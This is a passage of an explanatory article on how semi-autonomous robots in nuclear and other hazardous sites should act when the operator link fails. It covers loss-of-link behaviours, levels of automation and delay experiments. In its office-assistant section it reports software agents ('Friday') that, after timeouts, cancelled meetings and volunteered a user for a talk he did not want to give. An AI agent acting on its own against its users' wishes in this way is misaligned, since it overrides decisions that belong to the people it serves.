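# Human authorisation of semi-autonomous robots when communication fails in hazardous sites

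## How robots are operated from a distance and what happens when the link fails

Remotely operated robots work in places that are too dangerous for people, such as damaged nuclear reactors, collapsed buildings and mines. A person at a control station sends commands and receives pictures and measurements over a radio or cable link. The link is often slow in these places, and it sometimes fails during a task.

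How much a link failure matters depends on how the person and the robot divide the work. Schneider and Wildermuth (2016), in *Assessing the Search and Rescue Domain as an Applied and Realistic Benchmark*, describe a spectrum from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot's movements directly and continuously, to full autonomy, in which the robot completes its mission without human intervention. Supervised autonomy, often called semi-autonomy or supervisory control, lies between them. The robot plans and carries out tasks set by a person, who watches and can step in. Li (2019), in *Robotic Supervised Autonomy*, argues that real applications always involve some supervision, and that more dangerous operations involve more of it.

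Staged authorisation (a descriptive phrase, not one taken from a standard) is one way to organise that supervision. People divide the work into steps, and the robot carries out each consequential step by itself once a person has approved it. Each approval needs a working link, which raises the question of which decisions a robot may take alone when nobody can answer. The same question arises for an AI agent, a software system built on an AI model that takes actions through tools over many steps toward a goal. An agent also acts between human approvals and can lose contact with its supervisors.

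### A pipe cut in five steps

Suppose a robot with a gripper on one arm and a saw on the other has to remove a length of contaminated pipe from a reactor building. The job has five steps: approaching the pipe, choosing where to cut, gripping the pipe, cutting it and taking it away. Real pipe-cutting systems differ in detail but divide the work in roughly this way.

| Step | Teleoperation | Supervised autonomy | Full autonomy | Approval under staged authorisation |
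|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | Operator drives by joystick | Operator marks a destination; robot drives there | Robot finds the pipe and drives to it | Before the robot enters the room |
| Choose the cut | Operator judges from the video | Robot proposes a line; operator accepts or moves it | Robot selects the line | On the proposed line |
| Grip | Operator moves the arm and closes the gripper | Robot plans and makes the grasp; operator watches | Robot grips and checks its hold | Before the gripper closes |
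| Cut | Operator feeds the saw by hand control | Robot follows the line; operator can stop it | Robot cuts and detects when the pipe has parted | Before the blade starts |
| Remove | Operator steers the piece out | Robot carries the piece along a planned path; operator watches | Robot selects route and container | Before the robot carries the piece away |

Some of these approvals matter more than others. A poor approach wastes a few minutes, but nobody can undo a cut, so a site might drop the first approval and keep the fourth. The University of Birmingham's *Our technologies* describes an interface for nuclear waste that requires approval at the gripping step. The software draws a virtual gripper over the camera picture to show the grasp it has computed, and the robot carries out the grasp once the operator approves it.

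Designers also have to decide what the robot should do when it receives no reply. With approval by consent, the robot acts only if a person says yes. With approval unless vetoed, it might display the cut line, count down thirty seconds and start the blade if no veto arrives. This second rule saves the operator time when the link works, but when the link is dead, a veto cannot reach the robot and the blade starts anyway.

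Directed autonomy gives the operator even less direct control. The operator sets only priorities, areas or tasks, and the robots choose their own actions. For example, the operator might tell the robots to clear the north wall first but would not approve individual cuts.

### Why links fail in hazardous sites

Schneider and Wildermuth call for a two-way link that is continuous, fast, secure and usually wide enough for live video. This is hard to provide by radio indoors. Nguyen, Farrington and Pezeshkian (2004), in *Maintaining Communication Link for Tactical Ground Robots*, called the link the Achilles' heel of ground robot operations, because radios that can carry video work mostly along a line of sight and their signals weaken quickly behind walls.

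One remedy for a lost link was a convoy of small relay robots behind the main one. Each relay measured its signal to the one behind it, and stopped to pass on messages when the signal fell below a set level. In an abandoned underground bunker with thick concrete walls, each relay stopped just after it lost sight of the previous one. A high iron door threshold blocked one relay, but the lead robot still came out on the far side of the hill, with an operator driving it by video alone. Relays extend the range, but they add more machines that can get stuck. They were still in use much later. *Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response* (2022) describes a German nuclear emergency fleet, all of it teleoperated, with a relay station on a heavy tracked robot for work inside buildings.

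Steel disrupts radio links in a different way from distance. *Few common failure cases in mobile robots* (2015), which draws on experience with an inspection robot at the particle physics laboratory CERN, lists reflections from large metal objects and deep multipath fading as problems. Multipath fading occurs when copies of a signal reach the antenna by several routes and partly cancel one another. Signal strength can change greatly over a few centimetres, so a robot that stops when it loses contact may stop in a dead spot.

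A cable carries signals through concrete and can also carry power. The Quince robots at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant needed cables because radio signals did not reach them inside the reactor buildings, Nuclear Engineering International reported in 2012. But a cable has a fixed length, needs a spool, and trails behind the robot around every corner. One Quince was left in a reactor building after its cable snagged, and its successors carried an automatic winder. Thin optical fibre is lighter but breaks more easily. Nguyen and colleagues write that robots in Afghanistan and Iraq often ran over their own fibres, and often lost the signal when the fibres snagged or stretched around corners.

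Radiation damages the robot's communication electronics along with everything else on board. *Towards Robotically Supported Decommissioning of Nuclear Sites* (2017) identifies semiconductors as the weak point of robots in nuclear work and recommends hardened parts, shielding and routes that shorten exposure. *A Framework for Semantics-based Situational Awareness during Mobile Robot Deployments* (2025) explains that both the dose rate at a given moment and the total dose accumulated over time matter.

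Ordinary hardware can tolerate more radiation than one might expect. *Physics-Guided Robotic Radiation Source Localization along Arbitrary Measurement Paths in Unstructured Environments* (2026) reports that the four-legged robot Spot withstood 413 rem of gamma radiation, 82 times a worker's annual limit, without system failure. The same paper cites a test in which the power circuitry of a small single-board computer began to malfunction after about 111 gray. At 10 gray per hour, that computer would last about eleven hours, which is ample for a survey but may be too short for a robot that has lost its link and is waiting for someone to restore it.

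### Delay, low bandwidth, intermittent contact and total loss

A degraded link still works, but with delays, low bandwidth or interruptions. Link loss means no usable communication remains in one or both directions. These faults need different remedies, but all of them can occur at one site on the same day.

With a one-second round-trip delay, the operator sees a saw bind half a second late, and the stop command takes another half second to arrive. Darvish, Penco and colleagues (2023), in *Teleoperation of Humanoid Robots*, report that operators facing delay tend to adopt a move-and-wait strategy, in which they send a short command and wait to see the result before sending another. This works but is slow. Where the operator also feels the robot's contact forces through the controls, a round trip of only around 100 milliseconds can make the system unstable, because corrections arrive too late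 and increase the error. Variation in the delay, called jitter, makes matters worse. *Haptic Teleoperation goes Wireless* (2022) therefore lists jitter, along with delay and congestion, among the things a radio must control if it is to replace a cable in nuclear decommissioning.

Low bandwidth limits how much data can get through in a given time. Darvish and colleagues describe a robotics competition in which one channel carried 9,600 bits per second. At that rate, a 50-kilobyte camera picture takes about 42 seconds to send, while a short message such as "approved, start cut" arrives almost at once. Staged authorisation suits such a link fairly well if the operator can judge the cut from one still picture.

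An intermittent link may be fast while it lasts, but the receiving software needs a rule for data lost in the gaps. Darvish and colleagues list three: treat the lost packet as empty, repeat the last valid one, or interpolate. The choice matters for a saw under direct control because, if the last valid command was "advance", repeating it keeps the blade moving forward with no operator in control.

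Which direction of the link fails matters as much as how long the failure lasts. If only the video fails, the operator can still stop the saw but cannot see whether to do so, and any new approval is based on an old picture. If only the command direction fails, the operator can watch the blade enter the wrong pipe but cannot stop it. Aviation practice calls either failure a lost link, according to CFI Notebook's *Lost Link*, a training page for pilots. A single term may be enough for a drone that responds by flying home, but the distinction matters for the pipe robot because an emergency stop that still works after the video fails is worth keeping.

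### How a robot detects the loss

A robot has no direct sign that its link has failed. It registers only that nothing has arrived for a while. The common solution is a periodic signal, or heartbeat, together with a timeout. Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service*, part of the documentation for Spot, sets out one version. A program at the control end checks in at intervals, and each check-in must contain the correct reply to a number that the robot sent in the previous exchange. A wrong reply does not reset the clock. Spot's motors keep their power only while, for every registered program,

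*t*(now) − *t*(last valid check-in) < *T*,

where *T* is the timeout. Because the reply depends on the robot's last message, a correct one shows that both directions are carrying traffic. It shows this only for very short messages, however, and a link can pass them long after the video has frozen. Nor does a check-in from a program prove that a person is looking at the screen.

The length of the timeout *T* is a compromise. A saw that advances two millimetres a second cuts another centimetre during a five-second timeout, but a very short timeout stops the work every time the radio signal drops briefly. For this reason, the simulated robots in Ulam and Arkin's *When Good Comms Go Bad* (2004) ignored brief lapses.

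A heartbeat also helps distinguish a slow reply from a broken link. If check-ins continue but no approval comes, the operator may still be thinking, whereas nobody can answer once the check-ins have stopped. The robot waits in both cases under approval by consent, but the difference is crucial under approval unless vetoed. Freezing the veto countdown when the heartbeat stops would at least prevent a broken link from being treated as approval.

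### Four loss-of-link behaviours

When the timeout expires, the robot follows a loss-of-link behaviour that people have set in advance. It can hold, withdraw, finish the approved step or continue the mission. The aim is usually to reach a safe state, in which the robot can wait without causing or suffering further harm. Whether it can reach one depends on what it was doing.

**Hold.** The robot stops where it is. Spot's standard response to losing contact is to sit down and power off, according to Boston Dynamics' *AutoReturn Service*. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* warns that abruptly cutting motor power makes the robot drop, and recommends letting it settle first. In the pipe example, the half-cut pipe could sag and pinch the blade. The robot would then be trapped while its battery drains and its dose rises, in a place where contact may never return by itself.

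The robot can **withdraw** towards the last place where it had contact. Spot can retrace its recent path, and a United States patent, *Method for automatic recovery of lost communications for unmanned ground robots*, describes storing the operator's recent commands and issuing them in reverse. If the pipe robot reversed with its gripper closed, it would drag on a half-severed pipe and perhaps tear it open. Boston Dynamics, which makes Spot, cautions that the robot may make things worse by navigating alone, for instance if something has blocked the old path, and advises users to set the permitted distance as low as possible.

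Retreating to regain contact can also keep a robot from finishing its task. In Ulam and Arkin's simulations of two-robot teams, contact returned after 80 time steps when both robots retraced their paths, compared with 140 when neither tried to recover it. But only 34 per cent of the robots that retraced their paths reached their goals, compared with 95 per cent of those with no recovery behaviour. The retracing robots often regained contact, resumed the mission and lost contact again at the same obstacle. The simulations covered links between robots rather than links to an operator, but a robot that backs out of a concrete room and then re-enters it could repeat the same cycle.

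**Finish the approved step.** The robot completes what a person has already authorised and then stops. In a draft manual from the delivery company DroneUp, for example, a drone that loses contact first tries to retract and lock its winch. If the winch is still not locked after 105 seconds, the drone releases the line and flies home. For the pipe robot, the danger is that conditions change after the approval. If liquid starts to run from the cut, an operator with a working link would stop the saw, but a robot without a link will keep cutting unless it has a sensor and a rule for that case.

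**Continue the mission.** The robot proceeds to later steps as planned. One military drone does this by default on planned missions because, according to DeltaQuad's *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger*, the drone's users expect to lose contact when they fly with the radio silenced. Under staged authorisation, this behaviour in effect suspends the approvals while the link is down. The pipe robot would go on to steps that nobody had approved, and might carry a contaminated piece into a corridor where people are working.

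One setting for the whole mission is therefore likely to be wrong at some stage. Lamprecht's *Loss of RPIC Control Station Connectivity*, another draft procedure for delivery drones, varies the response by phase. An aircraft that loses its pilot's control station on the way out holds, and one already on its way home continues and lands. The response could also vary by phase in the pipe job. Withdrawal is reasonable during the approach, when the robot's gripper is empty. After the gripper has closed, withdrawal is a poor choice and holding position is probably better. Once the blade is halfway through the pipe, neither response is clearly safe, and completing the cut may leave both the pipe and the robot more stable than stopping would.

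## Theory: when a robot should wait, act or withdraw

Choosing a different loss-of-link behaviour for each phase of a job requires a way to compare the possible behaviours. Engineers have worked on parts of this problem since the 1960s, first for manipulators in space and on the seabed, and later for aircraft and office software. They asked how much authority a machine should have, how large a step it should take alone, and what it should do while its question to a person is unanswered.

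### Ten levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their manipulators and proposed a scale of ten levels between purely manual work and full automation. Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* explains that they wanted to counter a popular notion that a system was either automated or not.

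Most later writers use a shortened version of the scale. The table paraphrases the version in *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003), which is taken from Sheridan's 1992 work. The right-hand column shows what each level would mean for the pipe-cutting robot if the link failed just before the cut.

| Level | Division of work | Pipe robot after the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does everything unaided | No cut |
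| 2 | The computer lists every option | No cut |
| 3 | The computer narrows the list to a few | No cut |
| 4 | The computer recommends one option | No cut |
| 5 | The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves | No cut, because no approval arrives |
| 6 | The computer carries out its recommendation unless the person vetoes it within a set time | Cut starts when the time runs out |
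| 7 | The computer acts, then always reports | Cut starts; the report does not get through |
| 8 | The computer acts, and reports if the person asks | Cut starts; nobody can ask |
| 9 | The computer acts, and decides whether to report | Cut starts; any report does not get through |
| 10 | The computer decides and acts without regard to the person | Cut starts |

The ten levels of automation all differ while the communication link works, but when it fails they fall into two groups. The robot needs a person's input to act at levels 1 to 5 but not at levels 6 to 10. Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the person is told afterwards, so they are equivalent to level 10 until contact returns.

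### Levels 5 and 6 on a good link and a dead one

At level 5 the robot acts only if the operator approves, while at level 6 it acts unless the operator vetoes the action. The two levels give nearly the same result when the link is good and the operator is attentive. Level 6 saves time, which matters most when one person supervises several robots.

An invented example shows how levels 5 and 6 differ when the link is unreliable. Suppose that 5 per cent of the robot's proposed cuts are wrong, that the link is down for 10 per cent of proposals, and that the operator catches every wrong proposal that reaches them. At level 5 the robot never makes a wrong cut, but it stalls on one proposal in ten, nearly always over a cut the operator would have accepted. At level 6 it never stalls, but on average it makes one wrong cut in every 200 proposals. This calculation treats outages and errors as independent,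 but a room full of steel pipework could easily interfere with both the radio and the robot's sensors. Wrong proposals would then tend to come when nobody could veto them.

Delay reduces the operator's time to veto even while the link is up. If a message takes ten seconds each way, a thirty-second countdown leaves the operator ten seconds to look at the proposed cut and decide. Freezing the countdown when the heartbeat stops turns level 6 into level 5 during the outage.

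Level 5 also has a weakness, since an approval queued during an outage can reach the robot after liquid has started to run from the pipe. A designer can guard against this by giving each approval an expiry time and tying it to the specific picture the operator saw.

Level 6 makes most sense when inaction is the greater danger. If the radiation reading climbs and the robot proposes to retreat, silence should probably count as consent. A designer can put retreating at level 6 and using the saw at level 5.

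Aviation has faced a similar choice over protective actions. According to Inagaki, the collision-avoidance equipment in airliners works at level 4. It can instruct the pilots to climb, for example, and they should begin within five seconds, but it cannot move the controls. Pilots may ignore it if they are certain that it is wrong. Inagaki also describes a crash that supports giving automation more authority. In 1995 the crew of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, responded at once to a warning that they were close to the ground, but did not retract the speed brake they had extended earlier, and the aircraft crashed. Inagaki argues that automatic retraction could have prevented the crash and would have served what the pilots were by then trying to do. By the same reasoning, a robot ordered to withdraw should not need separate permission to stop its saw.

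### Freedom to sense and plan but not to act

A single level of automation is too coarse to describe a whole robot, because a robot does several kinds of work at once. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four functions that a designer can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action.

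The pipe robot could have a high level for the first two functions, level 4 for decisions and level 5 for actions. It would scan the room and calculate cut lines without asking, but it would not start the blade without approval. If the link failed, it could keep measuring and planning, and have an up-to-date proposal ready for the operator when contact returned. This would recover some of the time lost to the outage without giving the robot more authority over the pipe.

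However, sensing and acting are harder to separate on a robot than in a control room. To get a better view of the far side of the pipe, the robot may have to drive around it, which uses battery power and may snag a cable. A rule that leaves sensing unrestricted therefore needs a limit on movement.

Automated sensing can also weaken the approval that comes later. Inagaki describes aircraft that delay the fire bell during take-off so that it does not disrupt the crew at a critical moment. Even if the sensors detect an engine fire, the bell stays silent until the aircraft reaches a certain height, such as 400 feet, or some seconds have passed. A robot on a low-bandwidth link must filter much more heavily, because it can send only a few still pictures. If its software picks a picture that leaves out a second pipe behind the first, the operator's approval at level 5 is a weak safeguard.

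### Criticism of the numbered levels

Critics complained that the levels of automation did not help designers choose between them. Sheridan replies in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that the original report never meant them to, and that a scale of levels can take many forms. This is a fair defence of the 1978 scale, but it does not cover the 2000 model, which Parasuraman and colleagues presented as an objective basis for deciding what to automate and how far. The argument continued in a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, which opened with an article by David Kaber on the assumptions behind such frameworks, according to EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*.

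A single ladder also wrongly suggests that more automation must mean less human control. Adding a force sensor that stops the pipe robot's blade when it binds increases automation, but the operator still gives every approval, and a delayed stop command is less dangerous. The four functions partly solve this problem because they let a designer automate one kind of work without automating another.

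Designers traditionally assigned each function permanently to whichever party did it better, often using a list of human and machine strengths that Paul Fitts published in 1951. Inagaki's own objection is that an operator who is better on average may be worse when tired or hurried. He therefore wants designers to settle who does what and when. On airliners, for example, pilots usually steer and manage height themselves at take-off, hand both to the automation in cruise, and may take one back for the descent. He calls this alternation the trading of control. An operator's advantage over a robot also depends on the communication link, since a person with a frozen picture may judge a cut no better than the robot would.

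Trading control raises the question of who decides when to trade. A common principle in aviation gives the human final authority over the automation. During an outage, the operator can exercise that authority only through rules set beforehand. Without such rules, control passes to the robot because nobody else can exercise it. Inagaki describes the reverse case, in which strong winds force a crew to use a runway with no equipment for automatic landing. The pilots must fly a stressful manual approach over mountains, although nobody has judged that they would do it better than the automation. He concludes that qualitative argument cannot settle who should have authority, and calls for mathematical models, simulations and experiments.

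### Delay and the size of a step

The earliest quantitative work concerned delay. Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, tested a simple manipulation task and found that, under certain circumstances, they could predict completion time under delay from measurements that did not depend on delay. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, extended the work to complex tasks and found that most operators spontaneously adopted the move-and-wait strategy. This habit is so persistent that researchers had to impose a pace and a time limit to suppress it in the path-following tests of *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*. Ji, van den Boom and colleagues (2024) deliberately use a related act-and-wait strategy to stabilise remote driving under delay.

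Move-and-wait makes the cost of delay easy to estimate. In simplified form,

*T* ≈ *T*₀ + *N* × *d*,

where *T*₀ is the time the task takes without delay, *N* is the number of pauses and *d* is the length of each pause. An operator can rarely shorten *d*, which depends on the link, but a designer can reduce *N* by letting the robot do more between pauses.

Suppose each exchange with the robot involves a 30-second wait. If the operator sends 40 small commands to cut and remove the pipe, the waiting alone takes 20 minutes. If the robot does the same job in five approved steps, the waiting takes 2.5 minutes. Even if the operator spends a full minute studying each of the five proposals, the total is 7.5 minutes.

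Larger steps also make it less likely that an exchange will fall during an outage, because they require fewer exchanges. If each exchange has an independent one-in-ten chance of falling during an outage, the chance that at least one does is about 98 per cent for 40 exchanges and about 41 per cent for five.

When an operator approves fewer, larger steps, an error can run for longer before anyone sees it. An operator who sends 40 commands has 40 chances to notice that the gripper is slipping, but one who gives five approvals has to rely on the robot to detect most slips. Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) accepted this consequence in an article on manipulators for the Moon and beyond. They suggested a computer-controlled remote unit that could make limited decisions under supervision from Earth.

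In the late 1970s, a manipulator at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology could take a nut off a bolt without communicating with the operator at each turn. The operator could program the arm to grip the nut, rotate it half a turn and pull. If the arm measured more than a set force, the nut was still on the thread, so the arm let go and repeated the turn. If the force was lower, the nut was free, and the arm could put it in a box. The arm decided only whether to repeat the turn, based on one force measurement. The operator could press a stop button at any time.

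### How an office assistant failed when nobody answered

If each approval covers a larger step, fewer requests for approval will fall during an outage, but some still will. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) studied what a machine should do when it asks a person for a decision and gets no answer. Their evidence came from Electric Elves, a system that helped researchers at the University of Southern California with everyday office tasks. Each user had a software agent called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, order meals and volunteer its user to give a talk. Friday often lacked the information to decide well, but could not keep interrupting its user to ask.

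In the first version, Friday learned from users' past answers which action they preferred and when to ask them. Once it had asked, it waited indefinitely. Colleagues wasted time in meeting rooms because an absent user had not told Friday whether he was coming.

The developers then added a five-minute time limit, after which Friday made the decision itself if the user had not responded. Performance improved, but continuous use produced some dramatic failures. One Friday chose the wrong action when the limit expired and cancelled its group's weekly research meeting. Tambe's Friday, also after a time-out, volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give. It also cancelled his meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from a few examples. Another meeting was postponed almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, because one Friday was following a learned rule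 that did not account for the nuisance to everyone else.

Both versions have counterparts in robots. Unlimited waiting is approval by consent with no plan for silence. The five-minute limit resembles approval unless vetoed, because the machine acts if nobody replies. The limit failed because five minutes of silence gave Friday no new information about what its user wanted. Likewise, a robot that could not judge a cut safely before the link failed is no better able to do so when its timer expires.

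### Strategies for asking, waiting and buying time

Scerri and colleagues replaced the single handover with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of actions. Some actions pass the decision to a human or back to the agent. Others change the arrangements to allow more time, for example by postponing a meeting. In their notation, H(5)A means that the human has control for up to five minutes, after which the agent decides. D stands for an action that allows more time, so HDA means that the agent asks the human, arranges more time, and then decides itself.

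To compare strategies, they estimated four things: the quality of each party's decision, the chance of a reply at each moment, the cost of waiting, and the cost and benefit of buying time. If quality does not change over time, the expected utility of asking a human and taking control back at time *T* is

EU = ∫₀ᵀ *P*(*t*) [*Q*(human) − *W*(*t*)] d*t* + *S*(*T*) [*Q*(agent) − *W*(*T*)].

*P*(*t*) is the probability of a reply around time *t*, and *S*(*T*) is the probability that no reply has come by *T*. *W* is the accumulated loss from waiting. *Q* is the expected value of a party's decision, which accounts for how likely a mistake is and how much harm it would do. The integral covers cases where the human answers in time, and the last term covers cases where the agent must decide alone.

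The agent should eventually take back control if, at some point, the expected loss from waiting longer exceeds the difference in value between the human's decision and its own. But if the loss from waiting does not accelerate and the chance of a reply stays constant, the agent should leave the decision with the human until the human replies, because the case for waiting is equally good at every moment.

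A robot in a reactor building will often fail both conditions. A long silence usually makes a long outage more likely, so the chance of a prompt reply falls. Waiting may also do little harm for an hour and then suddenly do much more. If the battery lasts 120 minutes and the way out takes 20, a robot that has not left after 100 minutes will not get out on its own power. The theory then supports a deadline, at which the robot can withdraw instead of taking the action it asked permission for.

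Buying time is worthwhile when it prevents more loss from waiting than it causes. The pipe robot might back its blade out of the cut, switch off its lamps or move to a less radioactive corner. In Scerri and colleagues' plotted example, such actions had the most value when the chance of a reply was neither very low nor very high. The extra time is unnecessary if a reply is almost certain to come soon, and wasted if nobody is likely to answer. They also proved that no fixed number of delays is best in every setting. For example, each postponement of a meeting annoys people more than the last, which limits how many are worthwhile.

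Even within one office, users took five minutes on average to answer at a workstation, an hour on a handheld device, and about two days to decide whether to give a talk. The rule H(5)A did well when Friday's judgement was about as good as its user's, and very badly when the user's was ten times better. The developers therefore used a Markov decision process, which calculates the best action for each state from the probabilities of what may happen next. Each state recorded who had control, whether a reply had come and how much time had passed.

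The revised system ran around the clock for several months and made thousands of decisions about when to ask and when to act. Its developers judged these decisions consistently sensible, but users still wanted firmer control over some of them. The developers therefore added safety constraints that could forbid or require particular actions regardless of the calculation's result. A site could impose a similar constraint on the pipe robot, so that it would never start the saw without approval, however harmful it estimated waiting to be.

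### A worked example of waiting, acting and abandoning

The figures in this example are the author's own and do not come from any robot. Suppose that a correct action is worth 1 and that abandoning the step is worth 0. The robot chooses correctly 95 per cent of the time and the human 99 per cent. Each minute of waiting costs 0.01. If an error costs *L*, the scores are

act now: 0.95 − 0.05*L*

wait *m* minutes for the human: 0.99 − 0.01*L* − 0.01*m*.

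| Cost of an error | Act now | Wait 10 minutes | Wait 100 minutes | Abandon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.90** | 0.88 | −0.02 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.45 | **0.79** | −0.11 | 0 |
| 30 | −0.55 | **0.59** | −0.31 | 0 |

The bold figures mark the best choice when the outage lasts ten minutes. With an error cost of 1, which might represent a badly chosen parking position, the robot should act at once, because the human's better judgement adds only 0.08 to the score and eight minutes of waiting cancel that gain. With an error cost of 30, which might represent a cut into the wrong pipe, waiting ten minutes scores 0.59, compared with −0.55 for acting alone.

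In a 100-minute outage, the robot should still act when the penalty for an error is 1, and should now also act when it is 10. When the penalty is 30, the robot should abandon the step, because waiting scores −0.31 and acting scores even lower. Waiting breaks even at 69 minutes. A long outage therefore favours acting when the penalty is small and withdrawing when it is large, so it is not in itself a reason to give the robot more freedom.

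The robot cannot know at the start how long the outage will last. Suppose that an error carries a penalty of 30 and that the outage is equally likely to last 10 minutes or 100. Waiting until contact returns scores 0.14 on average, which is better than abandoning the task at once. But if ten minutes pass without contact, the outage must be the long one, and waiting another 90 minutes is not worthwhile. Waiting ten minutes and then withdrawing if contact has not returned scores 0.245. This is better than either simpler rule because the robot stops waiting once it knows the outage is the long one.

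### What the models take for granted

These calculations need probabilities that operators at a site are unlikely to know. With a penalty of 30 for an error, acting alone is better than abandoning only if the robot is right more than 96.8 per cent of the time. The example assumed 95 per cent, so if that estimate were two percentage points too low, acting would be the better choice. Engineers would need hundreds of comparable trials to tell 95 per cent from 97, and a damaged building rarely resembles the place where they ran the trials.

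The length of the outage is just as uncertain. The model of Scerri and colleagues allows for uncertain replies, but it depends on a realistic estimate of how likely a reply is at each moment. Scerri and colleagues could observe how quickly office workers answered, but a crew at a new site has no such record. The chance that a radio link recovers may also depend on whether the robot stays still or moves.

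The human's 99 per cent accuracy also depends on the operator being competent and up to date. Bainbridge (1983) noted the irony that designers may regard the operator as unreliable and try to remove that person from the system, yet still expect a human to take over in abnormal conditions. An operator who regains contact after an hour must quickly judge a scene that may have changed. If that lowers the operator's accuracy to 95 per cent, the same as the robot's, waiting has gained nothing. The models also assume that the human and the robot have the same goal. The off-switch game, a model from AI safety research, drops that assumption and makes the machine uncertain about what the person wants.

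Above all, the score of 0 for abandoning assumes that the robot has a safe state to go to. It may not have one when the blade is halfway through a pipe. If leaving the pipe half-cut scores −1 instead of 0, and the penalty for an error is still 30, waiting is the best choice for outages of up to 124 minutes. In longer outages, the robot should finish the cut alone, even though acting alone still scores −0.55. A designer can avoid this choice by having the robot check, before it asks permission to start the blade, that it can stop safely at any point in the cut.

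## Controlled experiments on delay, lost contact and shared control

The models of waiting and acting require measurements of how much a delay impairs the operator's performance and how well the robot performs without an operator. The first is easier to measure, because an experimenter can add a delay to a joystick or video feed. There is less evidence on the second, and the fullest comparison here comes from field trials with only two operators.

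### Precise work under delay

Ferrell ran his experiments on a simple manipulator that could move in two directions and grasp. Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, repeated the test with a more capable arm that copied the movements of the operator's arm and hand. Three students practised for four and a half hours and then did three tasks: stacking one block on another, moving a peg between two holes, and lowering a plate with a hole in it over an upright peg. Each task had an easier and a harder version, which differed in the size of the block or hole. In half of the 360 trials, two video recorders delayed the picture by 3.5 seconds.

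The tasks took about ten times as long with the delay. All three students began alternating between moving and waiting without being told to, and their times rose in proportion to the number of waits, as expected from Ferrell's results. The tenfold figure applies only to this delay and these tasks, and Black warned that the ratio would have been different with another delay.

Delay slowed precise movements the most. Black separately timed how long operators took to grasp, carry and position the object in each task. When the picture was late, positioning took a larger share of the total time and carrying a smaller one. In the plate task, the size of the hole made little difference to positioning time without delay, but with delay the smaller hole took significantly longer. Without delay, operators could make up for the flat television picture by moving the object back and forth until it looked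 aligned. They could not do this when the picture arrived 3.5 seconds late.

For the pipe robot, this suggests that an operator on a slow link could still drive the approach by hand, but the robot should line up the blade itself. Waiting also caused errors. The students had to hold the control arm still for 3.5 seconds at a time, and even their breathing could shift it. Sometimes they pressed the gripper against the table without knowing, which jammed it for several rounds of moving and waiting. A robot that holds its own position between approvals avoids the unintended shifts, and one with a force sensor could avoid the jamming.

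Black stopped any trial in which a mistake changed the task and had the student repeat it later. His times therefore come only from successful attempts, and measure how much delay slowed people but not how much more often they failed.

### How much delay an operator can tolerate

Much shorter delays affect a person driving a robot. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), ten volunteers with an average age of 23 used a joystick to steer a simulated robot along a route. The experiment delayed their commands by 0 to 500 milliseconds, in steps of 100. As the delay grew, the volunteers drove more slowly and strayed further from the route. Both changes first became statistically significant between 200 and 300 milliseconds.

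After allowing for differences between drivers, delay accounted for 67 per cent of the variation in speed and 81 per cent of the variation in distance from the route. Brain activity changed at shorter delays, between 100 and 200 milliseconds, in ways that other researchers have linked to a heavier mental workload. An operator may therefore be working harder before the driving gets visibly worse.

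Chen and colleagues also suggest 400 milliseconds as the longest acceptable delay, because they found no significant difference between 400 and 500. This is weak evidence for a limit. With ten people, the estimate is so uncertain that the true change in speed between those two delays could be nearly as large as the change between 200 and 300. Chen and colleagues also do not report whether they varied the order of the delays, so practice may have affected the results.

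*Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency* puts the threshold much higher, at 1.5 to 2 seconds, for a path-following task related to remote surgery. Above 1.5 seconds, people who could choose their own pace stayed accurate by pausing. When the experimenters imposed a pace, errors kept growing and some people could not finish within the 90 seconds allowed. The threshold is probably higher than in the driving result because a vehicle keeps moving while its driver waits for a response, whereas a surgical instrument stays where the operator left it. A site therefore cannot apply a delay limit from one kind of work to another.

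Software can recover some of the lost time by predicting what the operator will see. *Enhancing telesurgical safety with predictive digital twin synchronization* (2026) tested such an aid on operators moving pegs by remote control. The aid shortened the task by 2.2 per cent at a delay of 5 milliseconds and by 13.6 per cent at 900 milliseconds. At the longest delay, operators took about 242 seconds with the aid, which implies about 280 seconds without it. Unaided operators took 202 seconds at a delay of 600 milliseconds, so shortening the longest delay by a third would have saved about twice as much time as the aid did.

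### Missing commands and broken links

*TEAR* (2026) varied command delay and packet loss separately in simulated trials where a person remotely controlled a robot, with an orange as the object. Longer delays mainly made the successful trials take longer. Moderate packet loss had little effect on the success rate, but severe loss reduced it, because missing updates can leave the robot acting on old or incomplete commands. The reported times cover only successful trials, so they may understate the effect of severe packet loss.

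An approval should survive packet loss better than a stream of joystick movements, because the control station can resend it until the robot acknowledges it. If each attempt has an independent 30 per cent chance of being lost, at least one of five attempts will get through 99.8 per cent of the time. A joystick command that arrives on the fifth attempt may no longer be the right one. Resending does not help during an outage, because every attempt fails for the same reason.

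*TEAR* uses these results to argue that the robot should keep a control policy it can run without the link. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) argues that when a remotely driven vehicle has no automation that can take over, braking immediately after the connection fails is simple but unsafe. This is an argument about risk rather than an experimental result, and it applies to a robot only where stopping creates a danger, as it may halfway through a cut.

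### Search missions with and without an operator's commands

*Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) came closer to measuring what a robot team loses when its operator cannot give commands. It based its missions on the Subterranean Challenge, a competition in which robot teams search for objects underground.

The researchers first analysed four one-hour runs in a cave. The operator had driven the robots directly for only 3.6 per cent of the time, and the robots had detected 14 of the 16 objects that the team correctly reported. This raised the possibility that the robots could search almost as well alone.

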